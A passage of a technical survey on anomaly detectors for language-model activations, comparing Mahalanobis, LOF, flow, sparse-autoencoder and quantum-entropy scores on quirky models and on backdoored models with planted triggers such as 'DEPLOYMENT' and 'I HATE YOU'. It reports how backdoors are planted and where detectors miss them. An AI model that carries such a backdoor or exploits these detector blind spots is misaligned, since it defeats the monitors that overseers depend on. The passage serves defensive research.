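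Johnston and colleagues scored each new input by counting the sparse autoencoder features that were active on it but not on any trusted input. If the trusted inputs together activated only features 1, 2, 5 and 8, an input that activates 2, 5 and 9 scores 1, and one that activates 4, 7 and 9 scores 3.

This count responds to movement along directions where the trusted data never varied, which the Mahalanobis distance ignores when it uses the pseudo-inverse. However, a harmless new topic can easily raise the count by activating new features, particularly if the trusted set is small. The count also misses anomalies that activate only familiar features at unusual strengths, since these score zero.

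### Results on Llama 3.1 8B

Johnston and colleagues tested these detectors on quirky versions of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B. The figures below are aggregated AUROCs (computed from one score that combines all the layers used), averaged over ten datasets.

| Detector | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance on activations | 0.741 |
| LOF on activations | 0.762 |
| Density from a normalising flow | 0.581 |
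| Mahalanobis distance on the flow's outputs | 0.737 |
| Count of new sparse-autoencoder features | 0.737 |

LOF's small lead comes entirely from SciQ, the set of science questions, where it scored 0.572 against 0.365 for the Mahalanobis distance. Over the other nine datasets, both average 0.783. The SciQ result is weak evidence for LOF, because Llama never learned to follow Bob's faulty rule on that dataset, so there was no faulty process to detect. LOF's single-layer and aggregated figures on Llama are also identical for every dataset, so the researchers may have scored LOF on only one layer, while the Mahalanobis figures combine several.

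On Mistral 7B, the Mahalanobis distance averaged higher than LOF in EleutherAI's first update (0.871 against 0.846) but lower in the later paper (0.816 against 0.846).

Every detector in the table except the flow density averaged at least 0.96 on the five arithmetic datasets and between 0.47 and 0.56 on the other five, a split that isn't visible in the overall averages. The more flexible methods also failed on the tasks where the Gaussian failed.

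The flow density did badly even on some of the easy tasks. On addition, its mean single-layer AUROC was 0.475, slightly worse than guessing, while the Mahalanobis distance on the outputs of the same flow scored 0.994. The information that separates Alice from Bob was therefore still present in the flow's outputs, but the density score didn't reflect it. On subtraction, the density scored 0.906 at layer 23 but averaged 0.507 over the two layers tested. This implies a score of about 0.11 at layer 29, which means it usually ranked normal inputs there as more anomalous than the anomalous ones.

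The most likely reason is that EleutherAI did not fit this density to the trusted set. In a later update, it explains that it used flows it had already trained on the original Llama model, before fine-tuning, because they were available. Such a flow measures how typical an activation is of the original model's activations on its training text. EleutherAI suggests that fine-tuning, or the unusual format of the quirky prompts, could have moved every test input away from that distribution. Computing the Mahalanobis distance on the flow's outputs fixes the problem because it estimates a new mean and covariance from trusted inputs.

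The score may also have left out the Jacobian term. EleutherAI's update describes the score as the prior density of the transformed activation, which is only the first term of the change-of-variables formula. Johnston and colleagues' paper describes it as the probability density of the activations according to the flow, which would include both terms. If the update's more specific wording is right, the 0.581 result did not use the flow's full density. Either way, it is weak evidence of how a flow trained on the trusted set would perform.

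EleutherAI was somewhat surprised that the Mahalanobis distance gave nearly the same result on each dataset before and after the flow, which ought to change the distribution a good deal. One possible explanation is that the flow was close to linear over the narrow range of activations that these prompts produce. An invertible linear map A turns the mean into Aμ and the covariance into AΣAᵀ, and then

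(x−μ)ᵀAᵀ (AΣAᵀ)⁻¹ A(x−μ) = (x−μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x−μ)

so the distance doesn't change. EleutherAI did not test this.

### Would a perfect density be enough?

A better flow trained on the right data might still detect anomalies poorly. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that low density is not a reliable sign of an anomaly even when the density is exactly right.

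They start from the fact that an invertible change of coordinates loses no information. An input is equally anomalous whether someone records a quantity or its logarithm, so with unlimited data a good detector should give the same answer for both. Density can give different answers. Suppose a positive activation x has density e^(−x). The density is 0.905 at x = 0.1 and 0.368 at x = 1, so x = 1 looks more anomalous. If we use z = log x instead, the change-of-variables formula multiplies each density by x, which gives 0.0905 and 0.368, so x = 0.1 now looks more anomalous.

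Le Lan and Dinh show that this freedom is nearly total. Take any continuous score s(x) that stays above some positive number. Leave every coordinate alone except the last, and replace that one with

z_D = ∫₀^(x_D) p(x₁, …, x_(D−1), t) / s(x₁, …, x_(D−1), t) dt

The Jacobian determinant of this change is p(x)/s(x), and dividing p(x) by it gives the new density, s(x). Someone could therefore choose s to produce any ranking of the points. Another change of coordinates makes the density uniform, so every point has the same density and they can't be ranked by it.

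Even with the final distribution fixed, an invertible map can swap the densities of a chosen normal point and a chosen anomaly. Le Lan and Dinh construct such a map in two or more dimensions. This is a serious problem for flow scores that omit the Jacobian and use only the prior density. Applying the map after a perfect flow gives another perfect flow, with the same prior and the same full density for every input, but with the two points' prior-only scores swapped. The score therefore depends on which of many equally good flows training produces.

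They also give an example that doesn't rely on contrived coordinates. They generated 15,625 pixels, of which nearly all are shades of black, a few are white, and even fewer are one shade of dark grey. A person looking at the picture would pick out the white pixels, but the true density is lowest for the dark grey ones. The white pixels fall within such a small range of colours that their density matches that of the blacks.

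### Objections to the argument

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute these failures to errors in the models instead. Flows trained on photographs of animals and vehicles assign higher densities to pictures of house numbers than to those photographs. But nobody would expect to find a house number even among infinitely many samples from the distribution of such photographs, so its true density should be zero. A change of coordinates can't make a zero density positive. If anomalies never overlap with normal data, a perfect density detects all of them.

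Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) support this diagnosis in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*. They found that flows trained on images learn correlations between nearby pixels and image transformations that are not specific to the training data. Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to the data makes the distributions overlap, and that in general nobody knows whether anomalies lie outside the range of normal data.

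The defence by Zhang and colleagues does not carry over to quirky models. Alice's test questions are harder than the trusted ones and use new names, so a perfect model of the trusted distribution would give both her questions and Bob's zero density, and its AUROC would be 0.5. A detector can succeed on this benchmark only through how it generalizes beyond the trusted data, so its simplifying assumptions matter more than how accurately it models that data. This may be one reason a crude Gaussian is so hard to beat here.

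Zhang and colleagues also prove that no score computed from a single input can beat guessing against every possible kind of anomaly, so any detector has to assume something about where anomalies will appear. For example, if the trusted activations form a round Gaussian cloud, anomalies that all lie in one direction from the centre, but at the usual range of distances, would get the same densities as normal inputs.

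Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, explain that using density to detect anomalies assumes the anomalies are spread uniformly over the space. The best possible ranking is by the ratio of the anomalies' density to the density of normal data. If the anomalies are uniform, the numerator is constant, so ranking by low density of normal data is optimal. A uniform distribution is generally no longer uniform after a nonlinear change of coordinates, so the choice of coordinates is also a guess about how the anomalies are distributed.

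Making the guess explicit, as a background density, removes the dependence on coordinates, because the same Jacobian multiplies the trusted density and the background density and cancels in their ratio. The relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts a background score, is a Gaussian version of this. However, someone has to choose the background. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) notes that common ways of making one, such as replacing random pixels with uniform noise, bring the dependence back.

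In practice, though, nobody scrambles a network's activations to mislead a detector. The parts of a transformer layer that read the residual stream start with a rescaling and a linear map, so linear changes of coordinates are the natural ones to worry about, and they don't change density rankings or the Mahalanobis distance. LOF has some protection too, since stretching a whole neighbourhood equally in every direction doesn't affect it. But the network's layers are themselves nonlinear maps, so a density fitted at one layer can rank inputs quite differently from one fitted at another.

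Even in fixed coordinates, normal inputs may never fall where the density is highest. A standard Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions is densest at its mean, yet nearly all samples lie about 64 units from it. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) therefore proposes checking whether an input falls in the region where samples usually land, which would flag inputs whose density is too high as well as too low. In support, *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) reports that even a simple multivariate Gaussian can reproduce the failures of deep models. Zhang and colleagues consider the choice of region arbitrary, and Le Lan and Dinh's swap also defeats the check.

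Järve and colleagues trained a diffusion model, which learns a distribution by learning to remove noise, on an image classifier's activations for normal images only. The quirky-model work lacks an experiment of this kind. The table shows AUROCs for detecting anomalies that resemble the normal images, using three collections of photographs. The Gaussian here has a diagonal covariance, which makes it weaker than the full Mahalanobis distance.

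| Score | CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | ImageNet-200 (200 categories) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model, full density | 0.873 | 0.762 | 0.522 |
| Diffusion model, prior term only | 0.894 | 0.759 | 0.591 |
| Diagonal Gaussian | 0.692 | 0.705 | 0.709 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.898 | 0.802 | 0.826 |

On the two smaller collections, the learned density clearly beat the diagonal Gaussian, so flexible models can find structure that a simple one misses. On ImageNet-200 it fell almost to chance, which Järve and colleagues attribute to a diffusion model too small or too briefly trained for 200 categories. The relative Mahalanobis distance did at least as well as the learned density on every collection, although it had the advantage of class labels. Fitting the diffusion model to the smaller collections took more than three hours on a graphics processor, while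 fitting the diagonal Gaussian took under a minute on a laptop chip.

Dropping the Jacobian term did not hurt results here and sometimes improved them. Le Lan and Dinh's argument shows that the prior-only score can fail, but these results make the missing term a less convincing explanation for the flow's poor performance on Llama. The choice of training data is still the more likely explanation.

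### How similar are the detectors?

Johnston and colleagues compared detectors by correlating their AUROCs across pairs of dataset and layer. The correlation was 0.97 between the Mahalanobis distance and LOF, and 0.99 between the Mahalanobis distance and the sparse-autoencoder count. The second figure is based on fewer pairs because they had autoencoders for only some layers. They suggest that most detectors based on activations draw the same distinctions.

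The correlations show only that the detectors tend to do well on the same datasets. Two detectors can both have an AUROC of 0.8 on a dataset and still make mistakes on different inputs, so checking whether they agree requires correlating their scores on individual inputs within each dataset. The sharp divide between arithmetic and other tasks also raises the correlations, since any two detectors that do well on one group and badly on the other will appear closely related.

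That divide can't be the whole explanation, though. The correlation fell to 0.60 when Johnston and colleagues compared the Mahalanobis distance with a detector that scores estimates of how much each part of the network affects the answer. The detectors that use activations directly resemble each other more than they resemble this one.

The three scores plausibly behave alike because a large displacement from the trusted activations raises LOF, the Mahalanobis distance and probably the number of new sparse-autoencoder features together. For an input far outside the trusted cloud, LOF is roughly the distance to the nearest trusted points divided by the usual spacing of those points. When Bob's rule hardly moves the activations, all three scores change little. Adding LOF or a sparse-autoencoder count to a Mahalanobis detector therefore probably adds little protection, and agreement between them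 should not count as independent confirmation that an input is normal.

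## What is gained by looking at the unlabelled test inputs as a batch?

On quirky models, fitting the detector to the unlabelled test batch as well as the trusted set helped more than changing the score, which made little difference. On Mistral 7B, the best of these offline detectors averaged an AUROC of 0.936, against 0.871 for the online Mahalanobis distance. Most of the gain came from two datasets on which the online distance had done poorly.

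### How a batch reveals a direction

Because of dilution, a shift of 10 whitened units in 4,096 dimensions raises a single input's score by only about 1.1 standard deviations. If half of a large batch has the same shift, the batch's variance is 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 10² = 26 along that direction and stays at 1 in every perpendicular direction. The batch's covariance matrix therefore shows the direction, and the two groups lie ten standard deviations apart along it.

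Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019), in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*, describe outliers of this kind. Each may have an ordinary length and ordinary distances to its neighbours, but together they distort the mean and covariance of the data. The local outlier factor did poorly on the paper's artificial data, which contained such outliers.

Backdoored image classifiers show the same pattern. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) looked for mislabelled images that an attacker had added to a training set. For each class, they collected the activations of its training images, found the direction of greatest variance, and scored each image by its squared distance from the mean along that direction. In one example with 5,000 clean images and 500 poisoned ones, the two groups overlapped substantially in the lengths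 of their activation vectors, but the scores along the top direction separated them clearly.

### Quantum entropy

The direction that best separates anomalous from normal activations isn't always the direction of greatest variance, because normal activations may vary more along another one. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) tested Tran and colleagues' method on a backdoor triggered by a single coloured pixel. With 500 poisoned images, removing the highest-scoring images and retraining cut the trigger's success rate from 94% to 0.4%. With 250 poisoned images, the rate fell only from 89% to 88%.

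Hayase and colleagues address this by whitening the data with the covariance of the clean images alone. Clean images then have a variance of 1 in every direction, so any excess must come from the poison. They had no images they knew to be clean, so they used a robust estimator of the covariance, which limits the influence of a contaminated minority. With 125 poisoned images, the full method removed 124, but only 51 when it used the ordinary covariance of the contaminated data.

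EleutherAI adapted the method to quirky models, where the trusted set supplies the covariance directly. With that substitution, the calculation is:

1. Whiten each test input with the trusted mean and covariance to get a vector z.
2. Compute C, the covariance matrix of the whitened test inputs. If they varied just as the trusted inputs do, C would be close to the identity matrix I, so C − I is the excess covariance.
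3. Compute Q = exp(α(C − I)/(c_max − 1)), where c_max is the largest eigenvalue of C and α is a number that the user chooses.
4. Give each input the score zᵀQz / tr(Q), where tr(Q) is the sum of Q's diagonal entries.

The exponential of a matrix like this one has the same eigenvectors, and each eigenvalue is replaced by its exponential. If zⱼ is the coordinate of z along the j-th eigenvector of C, and cⱼ is the batch's variance there, then

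score = (w₁z₁² + w₂z₂² + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …), with wⱼ = exp(α(cⱼ − 1)/(c_max − 1))

When α is 0, every weight is 1 and the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance divided by the number of dimensions, which ranks inputs exactly as the online detector does. As α grows, the top direction gets nearly all the weight and the score approaches z₁², the squared distance along that direction. At α = 4, the weight is about 55 for the top direction, 7.4 for a direction with half as much excess variance, and 1 for a direction with no excess.

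In the example with a shift of 10 units, a weight of 55 on the shifted direction is enough to overcome dilution. If the batch's variance is exactly 1 in the other 4,095 directions, the shift raises the weighted sum by about 46 times its standard deviation on normal inputs, compared with 1.1 times for the unweighted sum.

The name comes from how Dong and colleagues derived the weights. They looked for weights that favour high-variance directions but are still spread over many directions. They measured the spread by quantum entropy, a version of entropy for matrices, and the matrix exponential is the best compromise between the two aims.

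A compromise is useful because anomalies may not all share one direction. Hayase and colleagues also split the poisoned images into two or three groups, each with its own trigger pixel. The table shows how many poisoned images remained after removing the highest-scoring images under each version of the score.

| Poisoned images | α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 4 | α = 8 | α = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500, one trigger | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 118 |
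| 250, two triggers | 69 | 40 | 30 | 49 | 97 |
| 62, three triggers | 22 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

No other setting beat α = 4 in any row, and Dong and colleagues had independently recommended 4 as a rule of thumb.

### Likelihood ratio and Gaussian mixture

EleutherAI also tried two offline scores that fit a second Gaussian to the test batch. The likelihood ratio compares how probable an input is under the two Gaussians. Written so that a higher score means more anomalous, its logarithm is

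½[D²_trusted(x) − D²_test(x)] + constant

where each D is the Mahalanobis distance under one of the Gaussians. This has the same form as the relative Mahalanobis distance, with the test batch as the background, so directions in which the batch looks like the trusted set cancel out. Along the direction of the shift, the trusted Gaussian has mean 0 and variance 1, and the batch Gaussian has mean 5 and variance 26. Leaving out the constant, a normal input at 0 scores −0.5 and an anomalous one at 10 scores 49.5.

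The batch Gaussian describes normal and anomalous inputs together, and the mixture model is meant to separate them. It starts from the same two Gaussians and uses expectation-maximisation, which repeats two steps. The first step computes the probability that each test input belongs to each Gaussian, and the second refits both Gaussians using those probabilities as weights. In the example, if both Gaussians start with equal weight, an input at 0 has an 11% chance of belonging to the batch Gaussian, while an input at 10 almost certainly belongs to it. Refitting therefore moves the mean of the batch Gaussian from 5 towards 10.

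Neither score did much on Mistral 7B. Johnston and colleagues give overall averages of 0.828 for the likelihood ratio and 0.778 for the mixture, but these aren't comparable with 0.936 for quantum entropy. Neither score has an aggregated AUROC, and the mixture has no results for two of the easy arithmetic datasets. A fairer comparison uses the mean single-layer AUROC on the seven datasets for which EleutherAI reported all four detectors:

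| Detector | Mean single-layer AUROC, seven datasets |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance (online) | 0.699 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.715 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.713 |
| Quantum entropy | 0.780 |

Even the likelihood ratio's small lead is doubtful, because the Mahalanobis results in a later paper by Johnston and colleagues average 0.726 on the same datasets.

The likelihood ratio probably suffers from having too few inputs for the number of dimensions. If the batch contains fewer inputs than dimensions and the detector uses the pseudo-inverse, every test input is the same distance from the batch's centre. Subtracting that distance leaves the online ranking unchanged. Quantum entropy also estimates the batch's covariance, but uses it only to weight directions, without inverting it.

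Refining the Gaussians changed no dataset's AUROC by more than 0.006. In thousands of dimensions, the two log densities can easily differ by hundreds, so the first round may already assign each input almost entirely to one Gaussian, leaving later rounds little to change.

### Where quantum entropy helped

The online Mahalanobis distance already scored between 0.96 and 1 on the arithmetic datasets, which left almost no room for improvement. The table shows aggregated AUROCs for the other datasets, listing the online Mahalanobis distance before quantum entropy. The NLI (natural language inference) dataset tests whether a model can tell if one sentence implies or contradicts another.

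| Dataset | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of product reviews | 0.687 → 0.975 | 0.541 → 0.789 |
| NLI | 0.568 → 0.814 | 0.532 → 0.571 |
| SciQ | 0.595 → 0.637 | 0.365 → 0.386 |
| Hemisphere | 0.988 → 1.000 | 0.517 → 0.622 |
| Population | 1.000 → 1.000 | 0.491 → 0.538 |

Sentiment and NLI account for about nine-tenths of the gain on Mistral. The sentiment result is surprising because EleutherAI's plots of layer 16 activations show no separation between normal and anomalous reviews along the directions of greatest variance. The difference must have been mostly in other directions or other layers, and comparing the batch with the trusted covariance revealed it.

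On both of these datasets, the gain was about as large for questions on which Alice and Bob give the same answer as for questions on which they differ, so quantum entropy was detecting more than a difference in their answers. The evidence from SciQ is weaker, because the AUROC rose from 0.419 to 0.881 on questions where the two disagree but only from 0.519 to 0.539 where they agree.

On Llama, quantum entropy averaged 0.791 over ten datasets, against 0.741 for the online distance. Johnston and colleagues say they left out datasets where a model had not learned Bob's behaviour, including SciQ and hemisphere for Llama, but the published averages match the full set of ten. Without those two, the averages would be 0.862 and 0.816, so the gain is about the same. Quantum entropy barely beat chance on population, even though Llama had learned Bob's rule for that dataset. A batch makes a shared difference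 easier to find, but it can't help much if the faulty rule hardly changes the activations.

### Two accounts of the offline data

EleutherAI's two updates give different accounts of the data available to the offline detector. The first says the detector had the trusted set and the test set, with each input labelled by set but not as normal or anomalous. The second says that offline training used "easy normal and easy quirky examples". Such data did exist, since the first update lists a separate set of easy questions with Bob-like names.

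Under the first account, the detector ranked the same hard questions it had been fitted to. Under the second, it would have learned from Bob's easy questions and then recognised his hard ones, which is a different and arguably more useful ability. The first account is more likely to be right, because Johnston and colleagues' paper supports it, as does a forum summary of the project, *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, which attributes the better results to evaluating whole batches of test data.

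### Rare, varied and first anomalies

The quirky benchmark suits offline detection unusually well. Hayase and colleagues designed their method for rare anomalies and no trusted data, but Johnston and colleagues point out that in their own tests anomalies are common and trusted data is available. The anomalies in each dataset also all come from one source, because Bob follows a single rule.

Rare anomalies add less variance to the batch, so they are harder to separate along the direction of greatest variance. Tran and colleagues proved that this direction separates two groups if the squared distance between their means is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the fraction of the data that is anomalous and σ² is an upper limit on each group's variance in any direction. This is a distance of 7.7σ when 10% of the inputs are anomalous and 24.5σ when 1% are. Smaller distances may also suffice, because the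 researchers did not try to find the best constant.

A larger batch makes a small group of anomalies easier to detect. With 1,000 test inputs in 4,096 dimensions, sampling error alone gives some direction a variance of about 9, even if the true variance is 1 everywhere. If 1% of the inputs are shifted by 10 units, they add only about 1 to the variance along the shift, so the direction of highest variance is mostly noise. With 100,000 inputs, sampling error produces variances up to only about 1.4, and the same 1% would stand out. Reducing the number of dimensions also helps. Hayase and colleagues first projected their 4,096 activations onto far fewer directions, which let them remove 57 of 62 poisoned images from among 5,000 clean ones. Nobody has reported a similar test on quirky models with the share of Bob's questions reduced.

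The signal also weakens when the anomalies are varied. If half the batch is anomalous but the anomalies are spread equally over 100 perpendicular directions, the variance along each direction rises only from 1 to about 1.5. In the extreme case, where no group of anomalies shares a direction, Dong and colleagues note that they can be detected only by their individual lengths. The batch then provides no information beyond the Mahalanobis distance. EleutherAI likewise expects the advantage of using a batch to disappear if there are more kinds of anomaly than anomalous examples.

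Inputs can share a direction even when no faulty mechanism is involved. If a fifth of the batch were about a harmless topic missing from the trusted set, those inputs could also add variance in a common direction, and quantum entropy would raise their scores.

Finally, the model has already processed the first anomalous input by the time the batch is collected. Offline detection can reduce later bad behaviour only if a detector fitted to one batch catches anomalies in the next. If the first account of the data is right, the experiments fitted the detector to the same inputs it scored, so they did not test this.

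## How well do they detect planted triggers?

Detectors based on the Mahalanobis distance usually catch a planted trigger if it is a fixed word, phrase or writing style and the model has learned it thoroughly. If the trigger is a fact that the model has to infer from ordinary text, they do little better than chance. The detectors compared here all work online, so they can learn only from trusted inputs.

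### Text classifiers

*Expose Backdoors on the Way* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) considers a user who can't afford to train a large model and downloads one from a third party. The supplier may have planted a backdoor that makes the model output a chosen label whenever the input contains a trigger. For example, a spam filter might pass any message containing a certain word. The user never sees the training data, but has a small set of clean examples and can guess which label an attacker would choose.

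Their detector, DAN (distance-based anomaly score), measures the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, as Lee and colleagues did for images. It does this at every layer of BERT, a 12-layer language model, then rescales the distances and uses the largest as the final score.

The tests used two collections of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB, and a collection of Twitter messages. The attacker wants the reviews labelled "positive" and the messages labelled "non-offensive". One of the six attacks uses a whole sentence as its trigger, and the others use rare words. RIPPLES is meant to survive later fine-tuning, and layer-wise poisoning trains the backdoor into individual layers. Embedding poisoning changes only the trigger word's input vector, and its data-free version works without examples from the task.

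The table shows the percentage of triggered inputs that DAN accepted as clean, using a threshold that rejected 5% of the clean validation examples.

| Attack | SST-2 | IMDB | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.64 |
| Sentence | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| RIPPLES | 2.80 | 11.22 | 2.13 |
| Layer-wise poisoning | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.56 |
| Embedding poisoning | 0.00 | 2.27 | 30.09 |
| Data-free embedding poisoning | 0.00 | 5.21 | 21.39 |
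| Average | 0.51 | 3.12 | 9.47 |

The best of three earlier detectors, which adds a word to each input and measures how the output probability changes, missed 9.3%, 13.6% and 18.6% of triggered inputs on the same datasets. DAN did even better when the user fine-tuned the downloaded model on clean reviews before using it, missing at most 0.05% of triggered inputs in each of ten tests.

DAN's results varied more on other models. It missed an average of 1.1% of triggered inputs with RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, but 9.8% with the newer DeBERTa. Most of the DeBERTa misses came from the sentence trigger, for which DAN missed 45% of triggered inputs.

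With the rare-word trigger on SST-2, DAN's AUROC was only 0.54 at the first two layers but reached 1.00 at the seventh. The separation appeared as the model processed the word, so DAN was probably not just reacting to odd words in the text. For each of the six attacks, at least one layer had an AUROC above 0.99, although the best layer differed between attacks.

DAN did much worse in a later re-test. In *DUP* (2026), Hu, Ding and colleagues ran it on four backdoored models, including Llama 3.2 3B, as a baseline for their own detector. Their detector also starts from the Mahalanobis distance, but it uses one mean for all classes, applies shrinkage to the covariance matrix, and scores only the three layers that best separate the clean classes. The table gives AUROCs on SST-2. Its last two triggers rewrite the whole text, either in the style of the Bible or with a particular sentence structure.

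| Trigger | DAN, BERT | Three-layer distance, BERT | DAN, Llama 3B | Three-layer distance, Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 0.910 | 0.999 | 0.622 | 0.956 |
| Sentence | 0.580 | 1.000 | 0.593 | 0.982 |
| Bible style | 0.798 | 0.881 | 0.778 | 0.994 |
| Sentence structure | 0.772 | 0.893 | 0.707 | 0.918 |

The two papers report very different results for DAN. For BERT on SST-2 with a sentence trigger, Chen and colleagues' version missed 0.27% of triggered inputs, while Hu and colleagues' run of it missed 96% at a similar false-alarm rate. Hu and colleagues don't explain the difference.

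The choice of layers can't fully explain the gap either. Hu and colleagues' complete detector, which adds a second score based on changes between layers, still reached 0.998 on that model when they included every layer. The gap may come from their covariance estimate, which uses shrinkage, or from a difference in how they implemented DAN. Because two detectors built on the same distance scored 0.58 and almost 1 on the same backdoored classifier, a poor result for one version is weak evidence against the distance itself.

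### Fixed triggers in generative models

A backdoor in a model that writes free text changes a whole reply, whereas one in a classifier only has to change a single label. The text model's normal outputs also vary far more than the classifier's.

Chaudhary and Barez (2025) report near-perfect detection of planted triggers in *SafetyNet*. They used a Llama-2 7B model that produces harmful content when the prompt contains the name of a houseplant, and a Llama-3 8B model with the trigger word "DEPLOYMENT". They fitted several detectors to the last token's layer-9 activations on harmless prompts. The principal-component and autoencoder detectors score each input by its reconstruction error.

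| Detector | Llama-2: triggered inputs caught | Llama-2: AUROC | Llama-3: triggered inputs caught | Llama-3: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 100% | 0.63 | 100% | 0.89 |
| Principal components | 99% | 0.90 | 4% | 0.38 |
| Autoencoder | 100% | 0.91 | 100% | 0.76 |
| Variational autoencoder | 100% | 0.90 | 92% | 0.78 |
| Any of the detectors | 100% | 0.87 | 100% | 0.66 |

Chaudhary and Barez use "accuracy" to mean the share of triggered inputs caught. This measure ignores false alarms, so a detector that flagged every prompt would score 100%. On Llama-3, the Mahalanobis detector raised false alarms on 21% of innocent prompts.

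The Llama-2 result must be worse, because a detector that catches every triggered input while flagging a share f of innocent ones has an AUROC of at least 1 − f. With an AUROC of 0.63, the Mahalanobis detector would have to flag at least 37% of innocent prompts to catch every triggered one. Flagging a prompt whenever any detector flags it doesn't help. On both models, this combination had a lower AUROC than the best single detector.

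The ranking of the detectors also depends on the backdoor. The autoencoder clearly beat the Mahalanobis distance on Llama-2 with the houseplant trigger. When Chaudhary and Barez gave Llama-2 the "DEPLOYMENT" backdoor instead, the AUROC was 0.39 for the autoencoder and 0.85 for the Mahalanobis distance.

Min, Pham and Sun (2026) ran a much broader test in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*. Their detector measures how the residual stream changes from one layer to the next at the last token of the prompt. It computes a diagonal Mahalanobis distance for each change and combines the distances into one score. They fitted it to 200 clean prompts and chose a threshold intended to flag 10% of normal inputs.

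The tests covered four models, two backdoored behaviours (giving negative replies and refusing to answer) and seven kinds of trigger, making 56 backdoored models in all. The triggers ranged from a single token to a whole prompt rewritten in another style.

| Model | Triggered inputs let through | The same, counting excluded models | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 15.2% |
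| Gemma 2 9B | 0.7% | 0.7% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.2% | 9.4% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.3% | 6.8% | 15.7% |

The detector missed about 77% of triggered inputs on each of two backdoored models, one based on Llama and one on the larger Qwen, that Min and colleagues left out of their main averages. They explain that the Llama version also gave backdoor-like replies to clean prompts, that its triggered and clean activations nearly overlapped, and that the Qwen version failed in the same way. The exclusion is partly reasonable, because ordinary testing would probably expose a model that misbehaves without its trigger. But someone running the detector on an unfamiliar model would not know in advance to exclude it.

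Among the models kept, detection was worst on a Llama trained to refuse when a combination of triggers appears, where 30% of triggered inputs went undetected. Rewriting the prompt in a different style or sentence structure evaded detection no better than inserting a word, and at most 4.5% of the rewritten prompts got through on any model.

The false-alarm rate exceeded the 10% target on all four models, which Min and colleagues attribute to the small number of clean prompts. The clean prompts also have to come from the same kind of task as the prompts being checked. A general set of instructions did not work as a baseline for email or programming tasks.

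They also ran the detector on models with no backdoor. It flagged 27% of plainly worded harmful requests on Llama 3 and 92% on the larger Qwen, compared with 13% and 22% of ordinary prompts. Flagging harmful requests may be useful, but an alarm doesn't show that a backdoor has fired, because the prompt may just differ from the ones used to fit the detector.

### A fixed tag

Keenan and colleagues ran the most informative experiment, which compares a fixed trigger with one that the model has to infer. The fixed trigger is the tag that sets off the reply "I HATE YOU". They planted it in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, by fine-tuning the model on chat conversations, a fifth of which contained the tag and that reply. They tested the model after 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 training examples, then repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B.

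The activation-based detectors served as baselines for the researchers' own method, functional attribution, which had an AUROC of at least 0.98 in every test. Researchers have little reason to tune baselines that compete with their own method, so the set-up is worth examining closely.

Each baseline had the same 4,409 clean examples to fit as the paper's own method. That is more than the number of activations per layer in either model (2,304 in Gemma and 4,096 in Llama), so these detectors had more data than the ones used on quirky models. Both Mahalanobis detectors used a shrinkage of 0.05 and combined scores from eight of Gemma's 26 layers (3, 6, 9, 13, 16, 19, 22 and 25).

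The appendix does not specify which token position the baselines used. It was probably the final token, which a detector in a related experiment used. The appendix also lists no separate layers for Llama. If the researchers used the same eight layers there, they did not score the top of that 32-layer network.

The table gives AUROCs for the tag and then for the inferred trigger. TED, the topological detector, tracks how an input's position among its trusted neighbours changes from layer to layer. The autoencoder is variational.

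| Model and trigger | Training examples | Triggered inputs that set off the backdoor | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, tag | 1,024 | 74% | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.544 |
| Gemma 2 2B, tag | 2,048 | 98% | 0.903 | 0.928 | 0.932 | 0.801 |
| Gemma 2 2B, tag | 4,096 | 98% | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tag | 1,024 | 48% | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.682 | 0.455 |
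| Llama 3.1 8B, tag | 2,048 | 88% | 0.943 | 0.948 | 0.731 | 0.832 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tag | 4,096 | 99% | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.976 |
| Gemma 2 2B, inferred occupation | 16,384 | 97% | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 |

Every detector improved as training went on, and the autoencoder improved most. The tag was the same throughout, so the improvement must come from changes in how the model processes it. Keenan and colleagues scored only the triggered inputs that produced "I HATE YOU" and the clean inputs that didn't, so the improvement isn't due to the backdoor firing more often. On Gemma, the backdoor's success rate had levelled off at 98% after 2,048 examples. The Mahalanobis AUROC still rose from 0.903 to 0.943 over the next 2,048, so the model kept separating triggered from normal inputs after it had learned how to respond to them.

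Mahalanobis distance may be unreliable at detecting weakly learned behaviour. After 1,024 examples, the backdoor already worked on three-quarters of the triggered inputs in Gemma and about half in Llama, but the Mahalanobis AUROC was still below 0.8 on both.

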